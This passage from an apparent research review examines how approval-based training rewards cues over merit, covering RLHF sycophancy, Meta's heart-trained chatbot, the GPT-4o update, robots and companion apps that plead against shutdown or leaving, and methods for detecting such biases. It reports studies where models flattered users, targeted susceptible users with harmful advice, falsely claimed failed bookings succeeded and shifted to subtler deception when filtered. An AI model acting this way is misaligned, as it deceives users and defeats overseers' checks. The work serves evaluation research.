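The reply has some merit, since the human readers didn't have time to read the passage either. But a person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Most developers would treat it as a bug if they discovered that their reward model lacked the text under discussion.

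People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the criticism of how those models were trained doesn't change that. The reading results are good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the facts, but not of how often RLHF has this effect when developers set it up properly. The programming result is more useful for understanding ordinary training, because the researchers stated its weak reward openly and based it on how people actually check code.

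An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this interpretation. When they trained models on the true reward, correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original training rewards. On the reading task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded persuasion.

Another team also found that approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On one of its tests, the answers contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

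### How a bias in ratings becomes a habit

A reward model can have all the relevant facts and still give higher scores to responses with a certain cue, if the raters it learned from favoured that cue. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens when a language model agrees with its users' mistakes. It analyses how raters' preferences affect the reward model's scores, and then how those scores affect the language model.

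The second stage is easier to follow with numbers. As described earlier, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the original model agrees with it in a share p of its answers and corrects it in the rest. After training, the share that agrees is

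**new share = p × A ÷ (p × A + (1 − p) × C)**

where A is the average of exp(score/β) among the agreeing answers and C is the same average among the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common whenever A is larger than C.

If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer and β is 1, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time will agree 54 per cent of the time after training. Training has the largest effect when the original model is split fairly evenly between agreeing and correcting. Agreement that starts out rare stays rare, as other rare cues do, so a model that gives the correct answer with high probability is fairly well protected.

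The average scores determine the direction of the change when the penalty is strong, but a few exceptional answers can outweigh them when it is weak. Suppose the model agrees half the time, and every correction scores 1. Most agreeing answers score 0, but 5 per cent of them are unusually charming and score 5, so agreeing answers average 0.25. If β, the strength of the penalty, is 5, training reduces agreement from 50 to 47 per cent. If β is 1, agreement rises to 75 per cent. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect agreement to fall in the second case too.

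The scores come from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Shapira and colleagues show that they depend on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, 60 per cent of raters choose the agreeing one. In the tenth, the correction is so good that 99 per cent choose it. The standard formula uses the logarithm of the odds of choosing agreement, which is about +0.4 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher average score. Good corrections can therefore offset a widespread mild bias towards agreement, provided that raters recognise them.

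Using raters with a wide range of opinions doesn't remove this bias. If raters reward agreement with the user's beliefs, the reward model can learn to favour agreement whichever side of a dispute the user takes.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by taking factual questions and adding a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, and the factual answers scored higher for the rest.

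The scores also predicted the effect of stronger selection. Choosing the best-scoring answer from more candidates made agreement with the user's mistake more likely on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence for the second stage of the mechanism. The first stage is mostly theory, because the experiments used finished reward models and did not vary the raters' bias. The mathematics also assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training.

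Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, chatbots that learn from their own users' ratings should become more sycophantic than those that learn from independent raters.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

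The clearest case from real use comes from Meta, whose chatbot users can react to a message with a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them with real users on at least a million prompts each.

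| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, not from users. Still, the test leaves little doubt that training on hearts led real people to give more of them, while the company's own measure of merit fell.

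The word "bye" shows how a cue can enter the training. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye. Saying goodbye more often did not make conversations better, even though a farewell had been a sign that a conversation had gone well.

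Most of the change was less absurd. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship advice and casual chat. Some users may have enjoyed this, so the extra hearts may partly reflect merit. Han and colleagues did not test the cheerful tone and the farewells separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. They also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a true answer had little advantage over a pleasant false one.

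### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the new version was far too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

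According to this account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

This explanation fits the experiments, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used memory of past conversations, and OpenAI has not described a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode is therefore weaker causal evidence than Meta's comparison, in which only the weight on hearts differed.

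It is better evidence about how such a change gets past a developer's checks. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. Any cue that won thumbs-up ratings in training would also tend to make the trial look like a success.

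### Finding the susceptible users

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Because the model has no information about these raters, it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. A user who rates their own conversation has often revealed a lot about themselves, so a model could learn to treat different users differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3, which had already had safety training, on ratings from other language models that played the users. In one setting, the user asked for therapist-like advice about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs.

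Most of the simulated users rated good advice highly, but some preferred encouragement to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions typically implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without these hints. This is a little like how cuckoo chicks may adjust their calls to their hosts, although the model adjusted to each user within a single reply.

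Behaviour that targets so few people is hard to find. If a model misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, a tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of those users. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the original model.

In another setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned a tactic that was harder to notice, which was to talk users out of booking. For example,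 it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

Adding ordinary safety data also did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

The researchers also asked the model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own supposed benefit. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches an answer, and Williams and colleagues found that training had skewed the reasoning towards justifying whatever behaviour it rewarded.

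The study's main weakness is that no real person gave any of the ratings. The researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are or how strongly they would reward harmful advice. Training a model to exploit real people in a crisis would be unethical, so direct evidence may have to come from companies' records of ordinary use.

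### When the cue is easier to improve than the answer

Training on approval doesn't always favour the cue. In the corrected reading experiment, the same general method raised accuracy by 23 points. On most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested, stronger selection by the reward model made answers more truthful.

In the cases that went wrong, the judge either lacked the facts or gave a rating that measured something other than the quality of the answer. The reward model in the original reading experiment didn't have the story, and the simulated traveller couldn't see the failed booking. A heart or a thumbs-up mostly records how a person feels about a message at that moment, even when the person has all the relevant facts. In both situations, a better answer earns little or no extra reward, so further training may only be able to make answers more appealing.

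Delaying the rating might help with some of these failures. A traveller who rated the model after arriving at the airport would have penalised the false confirmation, but the simulated users gave their ratings while they still believed they had a ticket.

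## Do infant-like looks and pleas change how people judge machines?

A robot can learn from people's approval much as a language model does. In one common method, a person watches the robot work and presses one key to praise it and another to criticise it. The robot favours actions it predicts will be praised. If people praise a cute robot more than a plain one for the same work, its cuteness is an approval cue. Text chatbots have no face to make cuter, but some plead with people.

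### Praise for a robot with a cute face

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) tested, in a small pilot, how a robot's cuteness affects the feedback people give it. Fourteen people watched a robot replay recorded attempts to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. A tablet on the robot showed one of two simple faces. The cute face followed Lorenz's baby schema, with large eyes set low, leaving a high forehead. The plain face had smaller eyes set higher. Each person judged four attempts with each face, two successful and two failed.

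Participants rated the cute robot 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain one 2.79. They gave the cute robot an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one (about 73 per cent positive), compared with 1.71 for the plain robot (about 63 per cent).

The difference in feedback is only suggestive. If cuteness had no effect, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 6 per cent of the time (one-tailed p = 0.061), which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give about 12 per cent. Eggers and colleagues concede this in their results but conclude that cuteness does have a statistical impact on feedback.

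The statistics also contain a small error. A paired comparison of 14 people has 13 degrees of freedom, which is what the paper reports for the cuteness ratings. For the feedback ratios it reports 14, which would require 15 people. This may just be a slip, and correcting it would hardly change the p-value.

Other problems matter more. The robot's gripper stopped working on the second day and recovered only for the last three participants. The order of the faces also affected the ratings: people who saw the cute face second rated its cuteness 4.29, compared with 3.71 among those who saw it first. The researchers report only the overall feedback ratio, so it isn't clear whether the extra praise went to successful attempts, where it would do little harm, or to failed ones, where it would teach the robot the wrong thing.

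Too much praise can stop a robot from finishing its task. Suppose a robot can walk in a circle of three steps, and its user praises two and criticises the third. Each lap earns a net point of praise, so the robot can collect more by circling for ever than by reaching its goal, where the praise stops. People can be this generous even without a cute face in front of them. In an earlier experiment by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, 17 per cent of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris very badly.

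Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for excess praise in a simple computer game. Their program turned some of a user's praise into criticism if the user had praised too many bad moves. It scored better than the standard program when two-thirds of the feedback was positive, though it still didn't reach a positive score in ten rounds. But the correction requires a separate measure of which moves are bad, and a robot with such a measure would need the user's feedback much less.

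### Cuteness and the wish to care

The evidence that people want to look after cute robots is stronger. Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, used pictures of 251 robots. One group of 156 people rated the robots' cuteness and the emotions they evoked. A separate group of 152 rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Each person saw about 50 robots.

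The cuter the first group found a robot, the more the second group tended to want to look after it, with a correlation of 0.77. Using separate groups kept one rating from influencing the other, as in Glocker's experiment with infant faces.

The researchers then estimated that people's emotions accounted for about two-thirds of this link. On a seven-point scale, a robot that was one point cuter scored 0.62 points higher on caretaking. Of this, 0.27 points came through stronger positive emotions and 0.14 through weaker negative ones. Emotions didn't account for the remaining 0.21.

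This breakdown assumes a direction of cause that the study couldn't test, because it didn't vary the robots' cuteness. A small, harmless-looking robot might seem both cute and in need of help without one impression causing the other. Cuteness is also hard to separate from positive emotion, because the same people rated both and the two correlated at 0.94. Perugia and colleagues call for experiments that vary cuteness.

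The correlations also describe only average opinion. The averages were reliable, but individual raters often disagreed about which robots were cute. People more inclined to attribute minds to machines found the robots cuter and were more willing to care for them.

Robots that looked younger were cuter, as baby schema predicts, with a correlation of −0.64 between perceived age and cuteness. Having a face correlated only weakly with cuteness (0.24). The database records whether a robot has a face but not the face's proportions, so the study provides little evidence about which of Lorenz's features matter.

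One experiment measured people's behaviour. Feng and others filmed people as they spent a minute with each of five faceless robotic soft toys, according to Perugia and colleagues. People showed more caregiving behaviour towards toys with a childlike shape and an infantile voice. Beyond a certain point, making the toys more realistic had less and less effect on this behaviour.

### Does a baby face make a robot seem trustworthy?

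Caring for a robot is different from trusting its work, and unearned trust from an overseer is more worrying than unearned care. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) tested whether babyish features increase trust. They used a Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask from behind. Thirty-two people saw eight versions of the face, which combined large or small, round or narrow eyes with thick or thin eyebrows.

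After seeing each face, participants rated its trustworthiness and played a trust game. They decided how many tokens to give the robot, knowing that the tokens would multiply and that the robot could choose how many to return. They never learned how many it returned, so they had little besides the face on which to base their decisions.

Round eyes increased trust on both measures. Faces with round eyes averaged 4.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.7 for faces with narrow eyes. Large eyes, which most people associate with a baby face, made no overall difference. The most trusted face had small, round eyes and thin eyebrows. Some participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", so they may have been too large.

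Perugia and colleagues review other studies, which had mixed results on trust. Chen and Jia altered five robots and found that more babyish versions seemed cuter and more trustworthy. Song and others found that babyish faces increased trust. But when Berque and others asked people to design virtual robots, the ones with babyish features seemed cuter, less intimidating and more approachable, but no more trustworthy.

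The effect may also depend on the robot's job. In experiments by Guo and others, people were more willing to interact with a cute robot for entertainment or a friendly chat, but cuteness made no difference for financial advice or car repairs. Maeiro and others found that cuteness attracted initial interest, while usefulness determined whether people accepted a robot in the long run. These results suggest that people give cuteness less weight when they need a robot to do a job well, although neither study measured whether people overlooked a cute robot's mistakes.

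Most people meet language models as text, without a face. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest that companies may avoid adding faces because they could make users feel less anonymous and less willing to confide. They argue that people trust chatbots largely because of how the chatbots converse, for example by sounding fluent or expressing empathy. If so, a chatbot is more likely to win sympathy by what it writes than by how it looks.

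### A robot that asks to stay on

The best-known experiment on pleas used a small humanoid robot called Nao. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with it. Participants planned a week's activities with the robot and played a question-and-answer game. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half the participants, the robot then begged them not to and said it was scared of the dark.

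Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the plea waited an average of 10 seconds before trying, while the rest waited 4.7 seconds.

The robot had chatted with half the participants about its birthday and its love of pizza, and had stuck to the task with the others. The friendly conversation made no significant difference to whether people left the robot on, but it did affect how long they hesitated after a plea. People waited 14.4 seconds on average after a businesslike conversation and 6.2 after a friendly one, the opposite of the pattern the researchers expected. Horstmann and colleagues think the plea was more puzzling from a robot that had shown no feelings before.

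Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they did so because they felt sorry for it, and six because they didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons included curiosity about what it would do next and fear of doing something wrong. This is fairly good evidence that a plea can change what people do, as well as what they say they feel.

But the experiment can't separate the effect of the robot's expressed fear from that of a simple request, because the comparison group heard nothing. People might also have complied if the robot had calmly asked to stay on to finish an update. Participants lost nothing by leaving it on, yet 70 per cent of those who heard the plea still switched it off.

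People may respond less to a robot's distress when someone in authority tells them to ignore it. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, researchers told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants showed compassion, but all of them went up to the strongest shock.

### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

Companion apps let people chat with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

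In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth of the manipulative ones implied that leaving would hurt the companion. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed to support users' wellbeing and never used these tactics.

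The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random. In a later experiment, other people read an exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye was slightly less warm in that experiment than in the first.

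| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
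| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The plea read, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It kept people in the chat more than twice as long as a neutral goodbye. But it was the least effective of the five tactics, and it made people much more likely to want to quit the app. Arousing their curiosity worked far better and didn't have this drawback.

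The plea doesn't seem to have worked through guilt either, since people's ratings of how guilty they felt didn't explain why they stayed longer after any of the tactics. Of those who replied to the plea, about half did so politely and a fifth pushed back. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another kept reassuring the chatbot after it wrote that it feared being left alone again. Much of the extra conversation may therefore have been ordinary politeness.

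These participants had talked with the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. De Freitas and colleagues did not study people who have confided in a companion for months, who may feel guiltier about leaving it. They found that people were as susceptible to the curiosity tactic after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but they didn't repeat that test with the plea.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how people react when a language model's output expresses fear or suffering. It measured how long people stayed in the conversation, but not whether a plea made them rate the chatbot's answers more highly. A plea to an overseer not to mark the model down might get a different reaction, because giving a higher mark takes less effort than continuing to talk.

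### Who chose the cue?

Almost all the infant-like features in these studies came from people, such as the designers who drew the robots' faces and the experimenters who wrote Nao's plea. A cute robot can still manipulate people in the biological sense if its makers chose its face because cute faces sell, and if the buyer ends up worse off. In that case the company benefits, so it makes more sense to call the company, rather than the robot, the sender.

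Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, who study home robots, describe cuteness as a possible "dark pattern", a design that pushes people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming*, they connected the robots' appeal with the risk to their owners' privacy, since a home robot can have cameras and an internet connection. In their later argument, as summarised by Perugia and colleagues, a cute robot may tempt people to start using it before they have thought about the terms of service, its big eyes may conceal cameras, and its apparent helplessness may give owners a false sense of control.

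The legal scholar Ryan Calo made a similar point in a 2026 newspaper article about home robots. His main objection, as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), is that "someone else designed and controls" the technology. These arguments about what cute design could do are plausible given the studies of trust and caretaking, but none of those studies measured whether people gave up more privacy to a cute robot than to a plain one.

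A cue that a model learns in training would be a different problem, because its developers might not know about it. None of the studies described here shows a model learning infant-like cues. The companion apps come closest, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' tactics came from training, the developers' instructions or something else.

The manipulative replies may also come from how the characters were written. On Character.ai, for example, users create many of the characters. The researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, including the two with the most manipulative replies. A clingy reply may simply have fit a character that someone wrote to be clingy. If users return more often to characters that beg them to stay, an app that promotes its most popular characters will also select for that behavior and spread it without any training.

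Whether training would favour pleas depends on what it rewards. In the farewell experiment, the plea extended chats by 26 seconds compared with a neutral goodbye, and the hint at something more to say extended them by 82. Rewarding longer chats would therefore favour pleading somewhat, but would favour arousing curiosity more. If training instead rewarded a model when users kept the app, the model might learn not to plead at all. When Meta trained its chatbot on users' heart reactions, the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, which is nearly the opposite of pleading with users to stay.

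A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, as Meta did, varying only the weight given to users' reactions, and then count how often each copy pleaded or acted helpless. Language models are trained on plenty of text in which people plead, so training on users' reactions could amplify that behavior.

### What if the need is real?

Ignoring every plea from a machine is the obvious defence against manipulation, but people who learned to do this would miss any real needs a future AI system had. Christoph Bartneck, a robotics researcher who ran some of the earlier switch-off experiments, comes close to recommending this defence. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports his view that "The robots of today do not care" and that nothing about their intelligence would justify keeping them on. That is a reasonable judgement about Nao, which spoke from a script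 while an experimenter controlled it from another room.

Some criticism of humanlike design assumes that machines can't have emotions. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) sort machines into four levels by how human they claim to be. At the highest level, a machine claims to have emotions or a lasting self, which they would allow only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide. They say in a footnote that they take no position on whether AI can be sentient (able to feel). Yet they describe a machine's claim to a self as a lie, on the grounds that machines can't at present have emotions. The claim may well be false, but someone who takes no position on sentience can't be sure that it is.

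People's sympathy is not a reliable guide either, because a description is enough to change it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, in which an AI was described as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing it as sentient made people give more moral consideration to AI in general, and had a larger effect than describing it as autonomous. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people grant more protection to AI they are told has experiences, though the increase is smaller than one might expect.

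A cuckoo chick exaggerates its begging, but it still begs more when it is hungrier. A language model's words may follow its internal state less closely than that. Earlier researchers had found a pattern of activity in language models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed.

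The models almost never reported pain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never did in the 2,880 trials in which Ferrara altered its activity. But a simple classifier could distinguish the pain pattern from sadness in the model's internal activity with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The pattern also changed the model's behaviour. When Qwen had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness pattern.

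The experiment shows that a model can be in a state that affects its behaviour without reporting it. It doesn't show that the models felt anything. "Pain" is the researchers' name for the pattern, and critics have argued that the pattern only marks pain as a topic. Ferrara also added it artificially, and this never made the models write about physical pain in their ordinary text. The two smaller models learned to report the pattern correctly after a little extra training, so a model's reports about itself depend partly on what its developers have trained it to report. If any AI system did have needs, the absence of complaints would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

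Rewarding pleas would also make them less informative. Suppose that one AI system in 100 has a real need and always pleads, and that 5 per cent of the others plead too. About 17 per cent of the systems that plead then have a real need. If training on approval raises pleading among the others to 50 per cent, that share falls to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the share falls whenever systems without a real need learn to plead more.

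As with host birds, even a small chance of a real need can be worth acting on if doing so takes little. Leaving a small robot switched on overnight uses only a little electricity, so someone who isn't sure whether it has a real need can reasonably leave it on. If operators keep a malfunctioning system running because it pleads with them, the harm could be far greater, so they would need much better evidence of a need than the plea itself.

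## How can evaluators tell a cue from merit?

By changing one feature at a time, biologists found out which features get a parasitic chick fed. For example, they dyed a hawk-cuckoo's wing patches and painted over the papillae in a great spotted cuckoo's mouth. Evaluators can edit an AI system's answers in the same way, and much more easily. But an edit that adds a cue often changes something else too, and evaluators can only test the features they think of.

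### A matched-pair test

An evaluator can test a suspected cue by making two versions of an answer that differ only in the cue and asking the overseer to choose one. The version with the cue should come first in half the pairs, because some judges favour the answer in a particular position. In a test with 400 answers, for example, the overseer might choose the version with the cue 248 times, or 62 per cent.

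If the overseer had no preference, the result would vary around 50 per cent with a standard error of

**√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points**

The result is 12 points above 50 per cent, nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The true preference probably lies between 57 and 67 per cent. With only 40 pairs, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the same percentage could easily be due to chance.

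Rankings of chatbots often use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the cue is worth

**400 × log₁₀(0.62 ÷ 0.38) ≈ 85 points**

If a model started using the cue in every answer without getting any better, overseers like this one would rate it about 85 points higher than before.

The same scale helps show whether a cue is supernormal. Suppose that without the cue, the overseer chooses a good answer over a slightly worse one 60 per cent of the time, a lead of 70 points. If the evaluator adds the cue, worth 85 points, to the worse answer only, and the two effects add up as they did for Tinbergen's sign stimuli, the worse answer leads by 15 points and wins 52 per cent of the time. If the good answer would win 70 per cent of the time without the cue, it still wins 59 per cent of the time when the worse answer has the cue. The effects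 may not add up this way, so evaluators should test such pairs directly.

An average over many questions can hide a cue that affects scores on only some of them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a standard benchmark at the time. Turning answers into lists barely changed its scores across a broad mix of requests (+0.02 points), but raised them by 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide. A list may be better for a how-to guide, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault.

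Matched pairs also work badly for cues that run through a whole answer. For example, an evaluator can't easily remove selective quotation from an argument without changing the rest of it.

### Did the edit change the merit?

Padding an answer can easily add content as well as words. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original sentence says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordier version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, suggests jogging or cycling, and mentions the hormone cortisol. Someone who preferred it might have wanted the extra information. Vagueness is even harder to separate from merit, because being specific is part of what makes an answer good, so a vaguer version is usually worse.

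When an answer's result can be checked, evaluators can confirm that both versions of the answer give the same result, for example by running both programs on the same tests. For other answers, they can list the claims, warnings and expressions of doubt in each version and discard any pair whose lists differ. The checker shouldn't know which version the overseer chose.

A language model that rewrites answers can also introduce unrequested changes. To cancel these out, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites of each answer, one with the feature and one without. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *RATE*.

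Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by checking whether starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, affected a review's score. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. Across the whole set, double rewriting gave an effect close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the vowel penalty estimated from a single rewrite grew as they added more.

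The correction matters for real cues too. When Reber and colleagues simply compared the scores of long and short answers, length seemed to have a much larger effect than it did after double rewriting. They suggest that much of the supposed bias towards length may come from poor measurement. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models.

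Double rewriting works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. If GPT-4o drops a warning whenever it makes an answer more confident, and adds one whenever it makes an answer more cautious, the warning will always accompany the cautious tone and the method can't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues also used rewriting models from three companies as a safeguard. A preference that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's side effects, although the three may share some.

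### Adjusting votes for style

Sometimes evaluators have only people's votes on ordinary answers, which differ in many ways at once. Chatbot Arena ranks models from such votes, using what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a strength, β, and the difference between two strengths sets the chance of winning, just as the difference between a reward model's scores does. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, describes how it added terms for style:

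**chance that A beats B = σ(β of A − β of B + γ × z)**

Here σ turns a difference into a probability, z measures how much the two answers differ in some aspect of style, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, z is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. A computer then finds the strengths and style effects that together best fit the votes.

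Length had the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold text. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one unit longer on the rescaled measure should win about 56 per cent of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. The measured effect of a style feature can therefore include the effect of anything that tends to accompany it.

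The adjustment lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena's later *Sentiment Control* also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone. With it, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result makes sense, because Arena had already complained that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

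The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose one model shows its working and another doesn't, and voters prefer the first 56 per cent of the time because the working is useful. If the working also makes its answers one unit longer, the calculation may credit the whole lead to length and rate the models as equal. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives step-by-step explanations as an example. Adjusting for tone has the same problem, because a harsh answer is sometimes a good one. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time, which Arena thinks is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

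The opposite error is to fail to adjust for a cue. If nobody includes a term for agreeing with the user, a model that wins votes by agreeing will look stronger. If only one model uses a certain catchphrase, and uses it in every answer, evaluators can't separate the phrase's appeal from the model's strength, however many votes they collect.

Voters' tastes also depend on the task. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site found style had different effects on answers from search tools, so it went back to unadjusted scores for those answers while it studied this. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models built from its users' votes. Any cue that swayed the voters could also affect these rankings.

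### Checking approval against known answers

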